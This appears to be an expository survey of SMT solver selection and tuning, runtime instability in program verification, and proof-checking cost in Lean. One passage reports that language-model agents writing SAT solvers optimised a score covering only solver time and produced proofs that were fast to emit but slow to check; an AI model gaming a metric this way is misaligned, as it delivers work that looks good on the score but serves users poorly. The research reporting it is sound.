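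A late selector works on the formula the solver will receive, which reflects both the translation and the particular assertion. It can also choose a solver for each obligation separately, which matters when no single solver can prove all of a program's obligations.

A tool can also choose a verifier from the program's source and then a solver for each query that verifier generates. For instance, if a selector first picked ESBMC, Sibyl could still save time on ESBMC's queries.

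## Tuning one solver, or building one for program verification

Selectors choose among fixed solvers, but a user can also change the order and settings of the procedures that make up a solver. A recent version of cvc5 has 494 options. Developers can tune a solver's settings for one kind of formula, or write a new solver that handles only that kind.

### What a strategy contains

A strategy is a short program that tells a solver which simplifications and procedures to run, in what order and for how long. In Z3, the building blocks are called tactics, and each works on a set of formulas called a goal. According to Microsoft's guide to Z3, a tactic can show that the goal is satisfiable, show that it is unsatisfiable, replace it with subgoals, or fail. Here is a strategy for bit-vector formulas:

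```
(or-else
  (try-for (then simplify solve-eqs bit-blast sat) 5000)
  smt)
```

The four tactics after `then` come from the tutorial *z3py strategies*, which uses them to find 16-bit numbers x and y such that x > y and their bitwise "or" is 13.

- `simplify` rewrites the goal into a simpler equivalent, for example x + 0 into x.
- `solve-eqs` uses equations to eliminate variables. If a goal contains z = x + 1, it can replace z with x + 1 everywhere.
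- `bit-blast` turns each 16-bit number into 16 true/false variables. In binary, 13 is 1101, so x | y = 13 means that three particular bits must be 1 in x or y, and all other bits must be 0 in both.
- `sat` runs a SAT solver on the result, which might return x = 13 and y = 0.
- `try-for` stops this sequence after 5,000 milliseconds, and `or-else` then runs `smt`, Z3's general-purpose procedure.

The order of the steps matters because eliminating a 16-bit variable before `bit-blast` leaves the SAT solver with 16 fewer variables. Users can also set options for a single step with `using-params`.

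### Choosing among 23 settings of cvc5

For formulas with quantifiers, cvc5's entry in the 2021 SMT competition ran 23 solver settings one after another, using time slices its developers had chosen by hand. Scott and colleagues tested whether MachSMT could do better by choosing settings and time slices for each formula. They ran every setting on 65,932 formulas from 16 logics for up to 60 seconds each, which could have taken up to 25,000 hours of solver time. They trained neural networks to predict the runtimes and tested the resulting schedules with a limit of 1,200 seconds.

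MachSMT solved 48,966 formulas, 898 more than the competition script, and its total PAR-2 score was 5% lower. The results for individual logics varied widely:

| Logic (formulas) | Solved by script | Solved with MachSMT | Change in PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUFDTLIA (728) | 698 | 728 | −93% |
| UFDTLIA (327) | 183 | 243 | −46% |
| UFNIA (13,463) | 7,988 | 8,144 | −2% |
| UFLIA (10,127) | 7,625 | 7,630 | +1% |
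| AUFLIRA (20,011) | 19,755 | 19,766 | +21% |

UFDTLIA is a logic that combines quantifiers, uninterpreted functions, datatypes and linear integer arithmetic, and many Verus queries use it. Choosing between settings of one solver worked much better on this logic than choosing between different solvers. When MachSMT chose between solvers, it did worse than the single best solver.

In AUFLIRA, MachSMT solved more formulas than the script but had a worse score because it was slower. With the penalties for unsolved formulas subtracted, the average time per solved formula was about 0.6 seconds for the script and 8.7 for MachSMT. The script evidently solved most of these formulas almost immediately, and MachSMT delayed them. A quick first attempt with the usual setting would probably avoid this delay.

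### Searching for new strategies

MachSMT can only choose from existing settings. Other tools construct new strategies, but the number of possibilities is huge. With 20 tactics, there are 160,000 sequences of four steps, even before considering options, time slices or branches, and testing each candidate means running it on a set of training formulas.

FastSMT, a tool from 2018, used neural networks and program synthesis to find strategies for three theories. *Layered and Staged Monte Carlo Tree Search for SMT Strategy Synthesis* (2024) describes its successor in this line of work, Z3alpha, which uses Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds each strategy one decision at a time, tests the complete strategy, and spends more of its later trials on the opening steps that have led to good results.

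In tests on six logics, Z3alpha did better than FastSMT, cvc5 and Z3's default strategy on most benchmarks. On one difficult set of QF_BV formulas, it solved 42.7% more formulas than the default. QF_BV suits this approach because a solver can simplify and translate bit-vector formulas in many ways before it starts its main search. In queries from deductive verifiers, much of the difficulty is in choosing quantifier instances. A single procedure does this, so reordering the steps around it may help less.

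### Language models that propose settings

Conventional tuners such as SMAC choose which settings to try next based on how earlier ones performed, without using the solver's manual. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave this task to language-model agents that could read cvc5's documentation, its source code and the results of all earlier experiments.

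Two agents, Codex and Claude Code, took turns proposing changes to cvc5's options. After each proposal, a fixed program ran the new settings on every training problem in one competition division and kept the change only if cvc5 solved more of them. The limit was 24 seconds per problem, and a separate tool checked every solution. Over about nine weeks, the agents made 4,545 proposals covering 13 divisions, and the final settings changed 78 options.

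Some individual changes had large effects. In QF_NIA (non-linear integer arithmetic), cvc5 solved 520 more training problems when it always used the relevance of assertions to guide non-linear reasoning. It solved 384 more with an option that makes it consider whether a variable is zero and try zero first, since a zero value removes every product that contains the variable. These figures compare each change with the settings at the time, so they don't add up to the total improvement.

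Other gains came from fixing a mismatch between the solver's schedule and the time limit. In QF_NIA, cvc5's built-in schedule could give its first strategy up to 420 seconds, so with a limit of 24 seconds the others might never start. Wang and colleagues tested the original schedule on 20 problems that the tuned settings had solved. It solved one and never reached a second strategy. Telling cvc5 about the 24-second limit raised the total to eight, and running five strategies in parallel raised it to twelve. Verifiers often use short limits too, so checking a solver's internal schedule could be an easy first step.

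The training set had 15,252 problems. Two thirds were 2025 competition problems that had timed out at least once in a preliminary run, and the rest were a sample from 2026. The table shows results on competition problems outside the training set:

| Division | 2026: official | 2026: tuned | 2025: official | 2025: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear integer arithmetic | 481 | 640 | 2,758 | 3,313 |
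| Equality and bit-vectors | 133 | 226 | 111 | 190 |
| Linear integer arithmetic | 754 | 826 | 3,124 | 3,477 |
| Bit-vectors | 1,140 | 1,142 | 6,892 | 6,808 |
| Non-linear real arithmetic | 556 | 504 | 1,883 | 1,654 |
| All 13 divisions | 10,941 | 11,304 | 46,349 | 47,394 |

The total rose by 2.3% in 2025 and 3.3% in 2026. On the training problems included in the 2026 competition, it rose by 23%. Overfitting probably explains some of this difference, but the training set also contained more hard problems, which left more room for improvement. The official figures come from competition records on different machines, so small differences mean little.

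Many of the later gains may have been noise. In the last phase, the program accepted 57 changes, 31 of which raised the number of problems solved by exactly one. Only one of the 57 passed a simple significance test. In non-linear integer arithmetic, new proposals had to beat a record of 3,396 problems, the best of ten runs of equivalent settings. One agent noticed that those runs had solved only 3,386 on average, but the acceptance rule stayed the same.

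It is also unclear how much the agents' reading helped, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare the agents with a conventional tuner. The researchers extracted 964 predictions from the agents' notes and could assess 471. Measurements supported 96 of those, contradicted 113 and were inconclusive for most of the rest.

These results provide little evidence about deductive verification. The competition track counted only "sat" answers, whereas a verifier needs "unsat". None of the formulas had quantifiers, so the agents had no reason to change the quantifier options. During the second and third phases, the check on each answer caught 6,661 runs in which cvc5 returned a wrong solution, often because of unusual combinations of options. Tuning for "unsat" answers would need a different safeguard, such as checking a proof of each one.

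### Writing a new solver for each family of formulas

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had agents write SAT solvers from scratch. They used 189 benchmark families, each containing formulas from one source. For each family, an agent got 80% of the formulas and up to two hours to write a solver for them, and could submit up to ten versions for testing. The other 20% were for evaluation. Writing a solver took 1.5 hours and cost $37 on average.

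Many of these solvers recover the original problem from the formula. One detects formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that they have no solution by showing that they require more rooks than the rows can hold. A general solver would have to search through combinations of values for the true/false variables.

Such a solver must supply a solution or a proof with every answer, and a formally verified checker tests that solution or proof, so nobody needs to trust the solver. Green and colleagues gave the solver 600 seconds per formula and the checker a separate 6,000 seconds.

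Green and colleagues compared the new solvers with four recent winners of the SAT Competition, using whichever winner did best on each family's training formulas. The new solver was better on 121 of the 189 families. Its PAR-2 score was better by a geometric mean of 12 times without checking time and 5 times with it. They had agents write three solvers per family, each for a different proof format, and used the one that did best in training, so this result cost roughly $111 per family rather than $37.

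On the purdom-instances family, the new solver's score was 917 times better than the competition winner's, but 3.6 times worse once checking time was included. The agent had found a quick way to produce proofs that took a long time to check. The agents had to minimise a score that covered only the solver's own time, so they had little reason to keep proofs easy to check.

The new solvers usually did about as well on unseen formulas from the same family as on the training formulas. The worst exception was a graph-colouring family in which one formula had renamed variables and reordered clauses. This formula happened to be in the test set, and the training set had none like it. It made the new solver's average score about 10,000 times worse than the baseline. Without it, the solver was 14 times better than the baseline, not counting checking time.

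Green and colleagues also tried new solvers inside five existing tools. On new inputs, the specialised solvers beat the built-in ones in two circuit-checking tools, even with checking time included. The team reports no such gain for the program verifiers CBMC and Kani, which run their usual solvers without producing proofs. Both verifiers also solve related formulas incrementally, reusing earlier work, and the new solvers can't do this yet.

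### Sundance leaves out most of a general solver

Shah and colleagues designed Sundance for program verification as a whole, a scope broader than one family of formulas but narrower than general-purpose solving. It has 13,612 lines of code, compared with 358,294 for cvc5 and 519,367 for Z3.

To keep Sundance small, its developers left out trigger-free methods of choosing quantifier instances, which verifiers usually switch off anyway. The solver also lacks support for non-linear arithmetic, bit-vectors and strings, and it does little preprocessing. It still supports 91.3% of the Verus queries in the test set, 93.0% of the Dafny queries and 97.1% of those from F*, another verification language. A verifier would need a second solver for the rest.

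The table shows how many of the supported Verus queries each solver proved:

| Solver | Within 1 second | Within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sundance, with proofs | 75.4% | 90.2% |
| Z3, with proofs | 62.1% | 97.7% |
| cvc5, with proofs | 60.7% | 95.3% |
| Alt-Ergo, without proofs | 54.1% | 82.8% |

Shah and colleagues think Sundance is fast on short runs because it does little preprocessing. Z3 and cvc5 overtake it when they have more time, and Z3 has better-developed heuristics for choosing quantifier instances. If a project needs checkable proofs, running Sundance for a second and then Z3 might combine their strengths. When Z3 doesn't have to produce proofs, it is faster than Sundance even on short runs and solves 99.8% of the queries within a minute. However, the comparison favours Z3 because all the queries came from projects already verified with it.

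The gap is much larger for some other projects. On queries from DICE*, an F* project whose queries have a median size of 14 megabytes, Sundance solved 25.6% and Z3 solved 96.8%. Sundance uses a simple method to find terms that match a trigger. This works well for Verus but becomes a bottleneck when there are very many terms.

A simpler solver might also be more predictable. Sundance finds all the matches for its triggers before it adds any of the resulting instances, so the order in which it adds them can't affect which matches it finds in that round. Its arithmetic component chooses its next step by a fixed rule. These choices remove some of the ways an irrelevant change to a formula could alter the search. But Shah and colleagues haven't measured whether Sundance's runtimes are more stable than Z3's, and they list instability as future work.

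### When tuning is worth the cost

Tuning takes a fixed amount of time, while the time it saves grows with the number of formulas. If tuning takes F seconds and then saves an average of s seconds per formula, the savings equal the tuning time after F/s formulas.

The cvc5 study used about 24,220 hours of testing, with four logical processors for each run. On unseen problems from 2026, the tuned settings solved an additional 2.9% of all problems. If each of these would otherwise have used the full 24 seconds, tuning saves an average of 0.7 seconds per problem and would need about 125 million problems to save as much machine time as it used. A practical project could stop much sooner. For example, testing on floating-point problems continued for about 229 hours after the last accepted change. An additional proof can also save far more than 24 seconds if it means someone doesn't have to rewrite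 the code or add annotations.

Specialised SAT solvers break even sooner because they take less time to write and often save much more time per formula. In simulations by Green and colleagues, running an existing solver was usually best for small workloads. Above 2,000 formulas, writing a new one was best for most families, whatever the number of processors. In the earlier example of 10,000 obligations, 1,000 reach a 60-second limit. A specialised solver that took an hour and a half to write would break even if it quickly settled 90 of these. It could save almost no time on the other 9,000, which already finish within a second.

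These calculations assume that future formulas resemble the ones used for tuning. In the cvc5 study, a family called SAT14 made up about 2% of the training problems in non-linear integer arithmetic but 17% of the test problems. Wang and colleagues found that switching off one option, interval constraint propagation, raised the number of SAT14 training problems solved from about 21 to 105 out of 110. But it lost 88 to 99 problems from a larger family, ITS, so they left the option on. On the 2026 test problems, cvc5 solved 420 ITS problems with the tuned settings, up from 189 with the original ones, but only 19 SAT14 problems, down from 146. A project that mostly produced formulas like those in SAT14 would have solved more of them with the original settings.

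The solver can change as well as the formulas. Shah and colleagues report that when Verus moved from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0, proofs broke in its standard library, its tests and six other projects. Settings tuned for one solver version, and runtime predictions based on it, may therefore need new tests after an upgrade.

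## How much runtime varies for the same obligation

Renaming a variable or reordering the assertions in a query can turn a quick proof into a timeout, even when the query's meaning, the solver, its settings and the machine stay the same. This instability limits the accuracy of any predictor whose features describe only a formula's meaning or structure.

MachSMT and the graph network of Hůla and colleagues ignore the order of the assertions, so each makes the same prediction for every reordered copy of a query. Suppose half of the copies take 1 second and the other half time out at 60 seconds, which PAR-2 counts as 120. A regression on log runtimes predicts about 11 seconds, which is far from the runtime of any copy. More training data wouldn't help, because the model's input is the same for every copy. GraSS does record each clause's position, but to use it fully, a network would have to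 learn how small changes in order affect a long search.

### How order changes the search

Given the same file, settings and random seed, a solver normally repeats the same search. However, its heuristics often produce ties, such as when two true/false variables look equally promising to set next. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* that solvers typically break these ties by the order of declarations and assertions in the input. Changing that order can therefore start the search on a different path, which may be exponentially longer or shorter.

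Order also affects which quantifier instances a solver creates, because the solver limits the depth of chains of instances. Terms in the query have depth 0, and a term from a new instance has the depth of the term that triggered the instance plus the quantifier's weight. The weight is normally 1, but a verifier can raise it for quantifiers that produce many terms.

In the earlier example with f(x+1) > f(x), f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0, Cebeci and colleagues set the cap to 3 and add a second quantifier, f(f(x)) > f(x+2) > f(x), with a weight of 3. The solver can now reach the term f(2) in two ways:

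| Route to f(2) | Depth of f(2) | Depth of the instance f(3) > f(2) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quantifier, used twice | 2 | 3 (allowed) | unsat |
| New quantifier, used once | 3 | 4 (blocked) | unknown |

Both routes are legitimate, so the answer can depend on which one the solver takes first. The same problem can occur even when the weights don't differ, if the solver derives that two terms are equal and must select which one to match. An unlucky order can also cause timeouts, because the solver may create many useless instances before the few it needs.

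### Mariposa's measurements

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, made the first systematic measurement of instability in program verification. Their tool, also called Mariposa, makes three kinds of change:

- **Shuffling** reorders the assertions in a query, roughly as happens when a developer moves a function or lemma.
- **Renaming** changes the names of functions, types and variables.
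- **Reseeding** changes the random seed that the solver uses for some of its choices.

A query with 100 assertions has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, so Mariposa tests a sample of 60 variants for each kind of change, with a limit of 60 seconds per run. It labels a query unsolvable if the solver can prove fewer than 5% of its variants, unstable if it can prove between 5% and 95%, and stable if it can prove more than 95%. Mariposa uses statistical tests to check whether the sample is strong enough evidence for a label. Sixty variants are enough to recognise a stable query, because a query with a true success rate of 95% would pass all 60 only about 5% of the time.

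Mariposa doesn't call a query unstable if its successful runs take 48 seconds or more on average, even if other runs fail, because the failures may only mean that the time limit is too short. It does call a query unstable if the three kinds of change lead to different labels, such as stable under shuffling and unsolvable under reseeding.

The study used 17,043 queries from six existing projects and took about 578 days of processor time. With the most recent solver version, 2.6% of the queries were unstable, and in one project the rate was 5.0%. Upgrading the solver often made a project less stable.

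A follow-up by Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, gives counts for five of the projects with Z3 4.12.5:

| Project | Stable | Unstable | Unstable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo (Dafny) | 1,914 | 93 | 4.6% |
| VeriBetrKV (Dafny) | 4,983 | 172 | 3.3% |
| VeriBetrKV (Dafny with linear types) | 4,999 | 256 | 4.9% |
| DICE* (F*) | 1,483 | 20 | 1.3% |
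| vWasm (F*) | 1,731 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 15,110 | 545 | 3.5% |

(The shares leave out unsolvable and inconclusive queries, so the total isn't directly comparable with the 2.6% above.)

Even these low rates can make a program fail verification, because every obligation must pass. Suppose a program has 400 obligations, ten of which are unstable and each pass 90% of the time. If the ten results are independent, the chance that all ten pass after a harmless edit is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Code under development may be less stable than these projects, whose developers had probably rewritten some of the proofs that kept failing.

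### Harder queries vary more

Mariposa's labels depend on whether variants finish within the limit. A query whose variants take anywhere from 1 to 40 seconds counts as stable, although no single number predicts its runtime well. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) measured this spread with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the runtimes divided by their mean. A CV of 0.2 means the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, whether the mean is one second or a thousand.

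They ran Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 reordered queries from the model checker ESBMC, the symbolic execution engine KLEE and the 2025 SMT competition. From each source they took a random sample and a sample of hard queries, which had timed out for at least one of the two solvers. The time limit was 20 minutes. If every copy of a query finished, they called the query unstable when its CV was at least 1 with 95% confidence. If some copies timed out, the true spread was unknown, so they used success rates of 5% and 95% as in Mariposa. The table shows the share of unstable queries:

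| Source | Z3, random | Z3, hard | cvc5, random | cvc5, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 8% | 29% | 6% | 9% |
| SMT competition | 5% | 14% | 6% | 12% |
| Symbolic execution | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% |

Evans and colleagues call the CV threshold arbitrary, and it is high. If half of a query's copies take 1 second and the other half take 1,000, the mean is 500.5 and the standard deviation is 499.5. The CV is just below 1, so the query would not count as unstable. The percentages therefore probably understate how often runtimes vary widely.

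Among queries whose copies all finished, those with longer average runtimes also had higher CVs, and the relationship was highly significant. Fixed overhead, such as starting the solver, could explain some of this, because it makes up more of a short run and reduces its relative variation. But if the pattern holds generally, total runtime will be harder to predict, because the slow obligations that account for most of it are also the least predictable.

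The evidence is limited because Evans and colleagues are a small student team at St. Olaf College, they only reordered assertions, and none of their three sources was a deductive verifier.

### Reducing the variation

Much of the instability in program verification comes from facts irrelevant to the proof. After an unsat answer, a solver can list the assertions it used, called the unsat core. In a typical query from the five projects above, at least 96% of the assertions were outside the core. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the queries to their cores, 78.3% of the unstable queries became stable, and 99.5% of the stable ones stayed stable.

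The core is only available after a proof, so their preprocessor, Shake, estimates which axioms are relevant by measuring their distance from the goal. If the goal mentions a function `sum`, an axiom that relates `sum` to `length` has distance 1, one that relates `length` to `append` has distance 2, and an axiom about sets may have no connection to the goal. If a quantified axiom has triggers, Shake assigns it a distance only after reaching all the symbols in one trigger, because the solver couldn't use the axiom before then. Removing distant axioms typically made queries three to ten times smaller and reduced instability by 29% on Z3 and 41% on cvc5. Both reductions are well short of 78%, so distance is only a rough guide to which axioms a proof needs.

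Developers can also choose the facts themselves. Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada (2025), in *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification*, extended Verus so that users can import quantified facts for a module, a function or a single part of a proof. Verus can list the imported facts that a successful proof probably used, so users can remove the others.

To measure how much extra facts slow verification, Bai and colleagues added 49 facts that Dafny includes by default to four Verus projects. Developers had to write 2% to 9% fewer hints, but about 2% of functions took twice as long to verify, and the worst slowdown in each project was between 3 and 19 times. One function went from 3.5 seconds to 43.6. The added facts were true and left the goals unchanged, so a predictor like Where4, which counts only what is in the goal, would not have predicted these slowdowns.

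Another remedy is to normalise the input, removing differences in order and naming before the solver starts. If a tool could turn all variants of a query into the same text, the solver would treat them identically. Doing this perfectly is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

Amrollahi and colleagues use an approximation. They replace the names in each assertion with numbers in order of appearance, so x < y and z < w both become 1 < 2, and sort the assertions by the result. They break ties by comparing how the symbols occur in the rest of the query. They then rename all symbols in the new order and sort any remaining ties again.

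The test used ten shuffled and renamed variants of each query. Each project has ten totals, one for the summed PAR-2 scores of all first variants, one for those of all second variants, and so on. The table shows Z3's results on the Mariposa projects. "Variation" is the median distance of the ten totals from their median.

| Project | Average total before | Average total after | Variation before | Variation after |
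|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo (Dafny) | 12,561 | 13,327 | 264.2 | 59.9 |
| Komodo (Serval) | 3,284 | 3,181 | 79.9 | 17.2 |
| VeriBetrKV (Dafny) | 12,623 | 12,612 | 414.4 | 169.0 |
| VeriBetrKV (linear types) | 24,889 | 23,971 | 203.6 | 172.7 |
| DICE* | 7,531 | 8,951 | 559.3 | 545.3 |
| vWasm | 2,919 | 3,018 | 9.5 | 0.2 |

Normalisation reduced variation in every project and in all 18 groups of formulas from the SMT-LIB benchmark library, and added less than 0.8% to the total time. Average runtime usually changed little, but DICE* became 19% slower and hardly more stable. In four of the six projects, the ten variants of a query still all differed after normalisation, although they had become much more similar. The totals can also hide variation, since a slowdown on one obligation can cancel out a speedup on another. Normalisation is designed to make runtime consistent rather than short,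 so an obligation whose normalised form happens to be slow will be slow every time.

Some instability comes from the solver's own design and can be fixed there. Since version 5.0, Z3 has kept the smallest depth it finds for each term, which resolves the ambiguity over f(2). Cebeci and colleagues tested the change on 100 versions of each of 55 queries from a Mariposa benchmark. "Unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (2025), Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues had suggested that instability often comes from fixable engineering problems. The drop in "unknown" answers supports this, but most of the timeouts must have other causes.

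Developers can use *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2025) to automatically diagnose instability that remains after they apply preventive methods such as Shake. The tool examines one failing query at a time, using differential analysis to identify quantifiers that may be responsible and to suggest repairs.

### Predicting a distribution

Because copies of the same obligation can have such different runtimes, a predictor should estimate a distribution instead of a single number. For example, it might estimate a 40% chance of finishing within 10 seconds and a 50% chance within 50 seconds. *Run2Survive* and the scheduling model of Mojžíšek and Hůla already predict probabilities over time.

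If a model is trained on only one run per formula, its predicted runtime spread combines differences between formulas with similar features and variation between reordered copies of the same formula. To separate the two, a developer would have to run several reordered copies of each training formula.

The distinction matters when deciding whether to retry a failed query. Many of the Verus queries that fail one ten-second attempt may fail in almost any order, in which case more attempts would solve few of them. If every query instead had Sundance's overall 86.7% chance of being solved in each attempt, six attempts with different orders would solve practically all of them.

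### Restarting with a different order

Suppose an obligation has a 40% chance of finishing within 10 seconds and a 50% chance of finishing within 50 seconds, and the total time limit is 50 seconds. A single 50-second run succeeds half the time. Five reordered copies with 10 seconds each all fail with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so at least one succeeds about 92% of the time.

The restarts also use less time on average. Suppose runs that succeed within 10 seconds take 4 seconds on average, and runs that succeed later take 30. The long run then takes an average of 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 29.6 seconds. Each short attempt takes an average of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6 seconds, and the restarts need 2.3 attempts on average, for a total of about 17.5 seconds.

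A proof of any copy also proves the original, since the copies have the same meaning. Zhou and colleagues relied on this when they collected unsat cores for the Shake study. If the solver failed on a query, they tried variants of it and translated the core from a successful variant back to the original. Evans and colleagues found queries that took almost 16 minutes in their original order but negligible time in the best order they tried.

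In general, let F(t) be the chance that a randomly ordered copy finishes within t seconds. Then k short runs of t seconds are more likely to succeed than one run of kt seconds if

(1 − F(t))ᵏ < 1 − F(kt)

In the example, this inequality is 0.08 < 0.5. If a solver is equally likely to finish in each second, however long it has been running, the two sides are equal and restarting doesn't change the chance of success. Restarts help when a run that doesn't finish early is probably stuck.

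Short runs do worse when an obligation takes a long time in every order. If every order takes 30 seconds, all five short runs fail and the long run succeeds. If the obligation is false and the solver can't find a counterexample, both approaches use the full 50 seconds without a result. It is rarely clear in advance which case applies, so rules for dividing a budget have to rely on estimates of F.

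A proof that succeeds in only one order out of five may fail after the next edit. Saving the successful order and random seed makes the proof repeatable for the same query, but it could still fail once the query changes.

### Counting steps instead of seconds

Some runtime variation is unrelated to the search, for example when other programs slow the machine down. To avoid this, some solvers can limit the number of internal operations instead of the time. Z3 calls this limit `rlimit`, and GNATprove's default limit of 100 reasoning steps serves the same purpose. The count should be the same on every machine if the query, solver version, settings and seed are the same.

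Suppose a proof needs 2 million units, which take 4 seconds on a laptop and 9 on a busy server. With a 5-second limit, it passes on the laptop but fails on the server. With a limit of 3 million units, it passes on both. If renaming a variable then leads to a search that needs 40 million units, the proof fails on both machines. The unit limit makes this failure repeatable, but it doesn't make the proof less sensitive to small changes such as the renaming.

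Zhou and colleagues measured runtime in seconds for Mariposa because resource counts often omit some of the work, such as operations inside the arithmetic module. Counts may also change between versions of a solver and aren't comparable between solvers. When training a predictor, counts are useful for combining runs of one solver version from different machines. But choosing between Z3 and cvc5, or planning a night of machine time, still requires an estimate in seconds, and the number of seconds per resource unit can differ between obligations.

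## Checking formal proofs in Lean and Isabelle

A formal proof in a proof assistant contains the argument as well as the statement to be proved, so the checker mostly replays existing steps. This usually takes much less computation than searching for a proof, which a solver has to do when it is given only a proof obligation. However, a step can itself be an instruction to search, and the checking time then becomes hard to predict again.

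Much of the recent work on machine-written proofs uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Its mathematical library, Mathlib, has over 250,000 theorems (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, *AXLE*, 2026).

### Loading, elaboration and the kernel

Here are two Lean proofs of the same fact about natural numbers:

```
example (a b : Nat) (h : a < b) : a ≤ b := Nat.le_of_lt h
example (a b : Nat) (h : a < b) : a ≤ b := by omega
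```

The first applies a library theorem to the hypothesis `h`. The second calls a tactic, which is a small program that builds part of a proof. This tactic, `omega`, handles integer arithmetic and has to construct an argument.

Before Lean can check either proof, it has to load the libraries the file imports. Loading Mathlib took about four seconds per proof in tests by Xin and colleagues.

The next step that takes computing time is elaboration, which turns the text into a proof term, an expression that spells out every detail. As de Moura, Avigad and colleagues (2015) explain in *Elaboration in Dependent Type Theory*, elaboration includes inferring what the author left implicit, running tactics and carrying out computations. *ImProver 2* (2026) describes a tactic proof as a series of holes. Each tactic fills one hole with a term, which may contain new holes for later tactics to fill.

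Finally, the kernel, a small trusted program, checks the finished term. It doesn't need to know how the tactics found it.

Which part of checking takes the most time depends on the task. Some provers try many tactics at the same point in a proof, and *Keep the Proof State Live* (2026) found that loading libraries and repeating the earlier part of the proof took over 99% of the time for each attempt. Saving Lean's state once and copying it for every attempt made the search 5.6 to 50 times faster on 48 competition problems. *VERITAS* (2026) instead puts all the candidates for a step into one file, so that Lean loads Mathlib only once. *Aristotle* (2025) tests tactics in running Lean processes, then checks the complete proof as a separate file to catch kernel errors.

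The kernel can also be slow if a proof relies on computation. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes about 485,000 lines of Lean that verify a compiler written in 6,500 lines of C. One step confirms that the compiled program file matches the copy used in the proof. This step takes about 80 seconds and uses `decide +kernel`, which makes the kernel evaluate a yes/no test. But Lean rechecks only the modules affected by a change, so editing one function mostly means rechecking that function's proof.

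### Short scripts that take a long time

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, compare two proofs of a competition problem. Four natural numbers satisfy abcd = 8!, ab + a + b = 524, bc + b + c = 146 and cd + c + d = 104, and the task is to prove that a − d = 10. The core of the short proof is:

```
have : b <= 525 := by nlinarith
interval_cases b <;> simp_all
<;> nlinarith
```

The tactic `interval_cases` splits the proof into 526 cases, one for each value of b from 0 to 525. Lean then runs `simp_all` on every case to simplify the hypotheses and the goal. On any cases that remain, it runs `nlinarith`, which searches for an argument about products and inequalities.

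The other proof is over 130 lines long but compiles more than 20 times faster than the short one. It starts by adding 1 to both sides of the last three equations, which gives (a+1)(b+1) = 525, (b+1)(c+1) = 147 and (c+1)(d+1) = 105. It then derives b = 20, a = 24, c = 6 and d = 14.

Replacing 525 with 5250 in the short proof would add only one character but create about ten times as many cases. A proof's length and symbol count therefore leave out much of what determines how much computation it takes to check. Lu, Kong and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a proof's length and its compilation time.

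Script length is somewhat useful for predicting checking time, since a longer proof generally has more steps to check. But shortening a proof often means replacing explicit steps with a tactic that has to search for them, which can take longer. *Type Safety via Hoare Logic with Separation and Pure Types* (2026) reports that a tactic made its scripts more compact but modestly increased elaboration time. Most of its examples took less than a second, but one, about inserting into a balanced tree, took about 15 of the suite's 39 seconds.

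A prover can also learn to avoid slow tactics. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) trained one model to find proofs that run quickly in Lean, which reduced the tactic timeout rate by 40%.

### Time, heartbeats and recursion depth

Lean can limit the work done on each declaration by counting heartbeats, which are based on memory allocations. The default limit is 200,000 heartbeats. Like Z3's `rlimit`, the count is much more repeatable than a time in seconds. Lu, Kong and colleagues used heartbeat counts for research projects in which they couldn't time each proof separately.

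A separate limit, `maxRecDepth`, restricts how deeply function calls can nest. A proof can reach this limit quickly, with most of its heartbeats unused. Raising the limit may fix the proof, but giving it more time would not help.

Services that check many proofs also need a limit in seconds, so that a stuck proof can't occupy a processor indefinitely. Whether a proof finishes within that limit depends on how busy the machine is. Xin and colleagues increased the number of proofs running at once on an eight-processor machine from eight to sixteen. The median time per proof rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds, and the machine checked no more proofs per second.

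### Checking thousands of machine-written proofs

Xin and colleagues checked 5,000 machine-written proofs of competition problems in three ways, with eight processors and a limit of 150 seconds per proof. Their cloud service AXLE and the Kimina Lean Server both keep Mathlib loaded, while the third method restarted Lean for every proof.

| Method | Median time (s) | 90th percentile (s) | Proofs per second |
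|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 1.05 | 5.96 | 2.09 |
| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 | 6.38 | 2.13 |
| Lean started afresh | 5.14 | 9.81 | 1.03 |

All three accepted 4,708 proofs, rejected 287 and timed out on five. AXLE averaged about 3.8 seconds per proof, well above the median, because a few proofs took much longer than the rest.

Other proofs take far more compute to check. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) used 64 parallel workers to check proof attempts from three public provers. With a limit of 180 seconds per command and 800,000 heartbeats, they processed 0.835 attempts per second, even though they also kept the libraries loaded. At this rate, 10,000 attempts would take 3.3 hours on 64 workers, compared with 80 minutes for 10,000 proofs on eight processors at AXLE's rate.

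Differences between the proofs probably explain much of the gap, though the two machines also differed. Xin and colleagues took their proofs from a collection in which about 94% were known to compile, while only 41% of the labelled attempts in the other benchmark were valid. Throughput measured on one collection is therefore a poor predictor of throughput on another.

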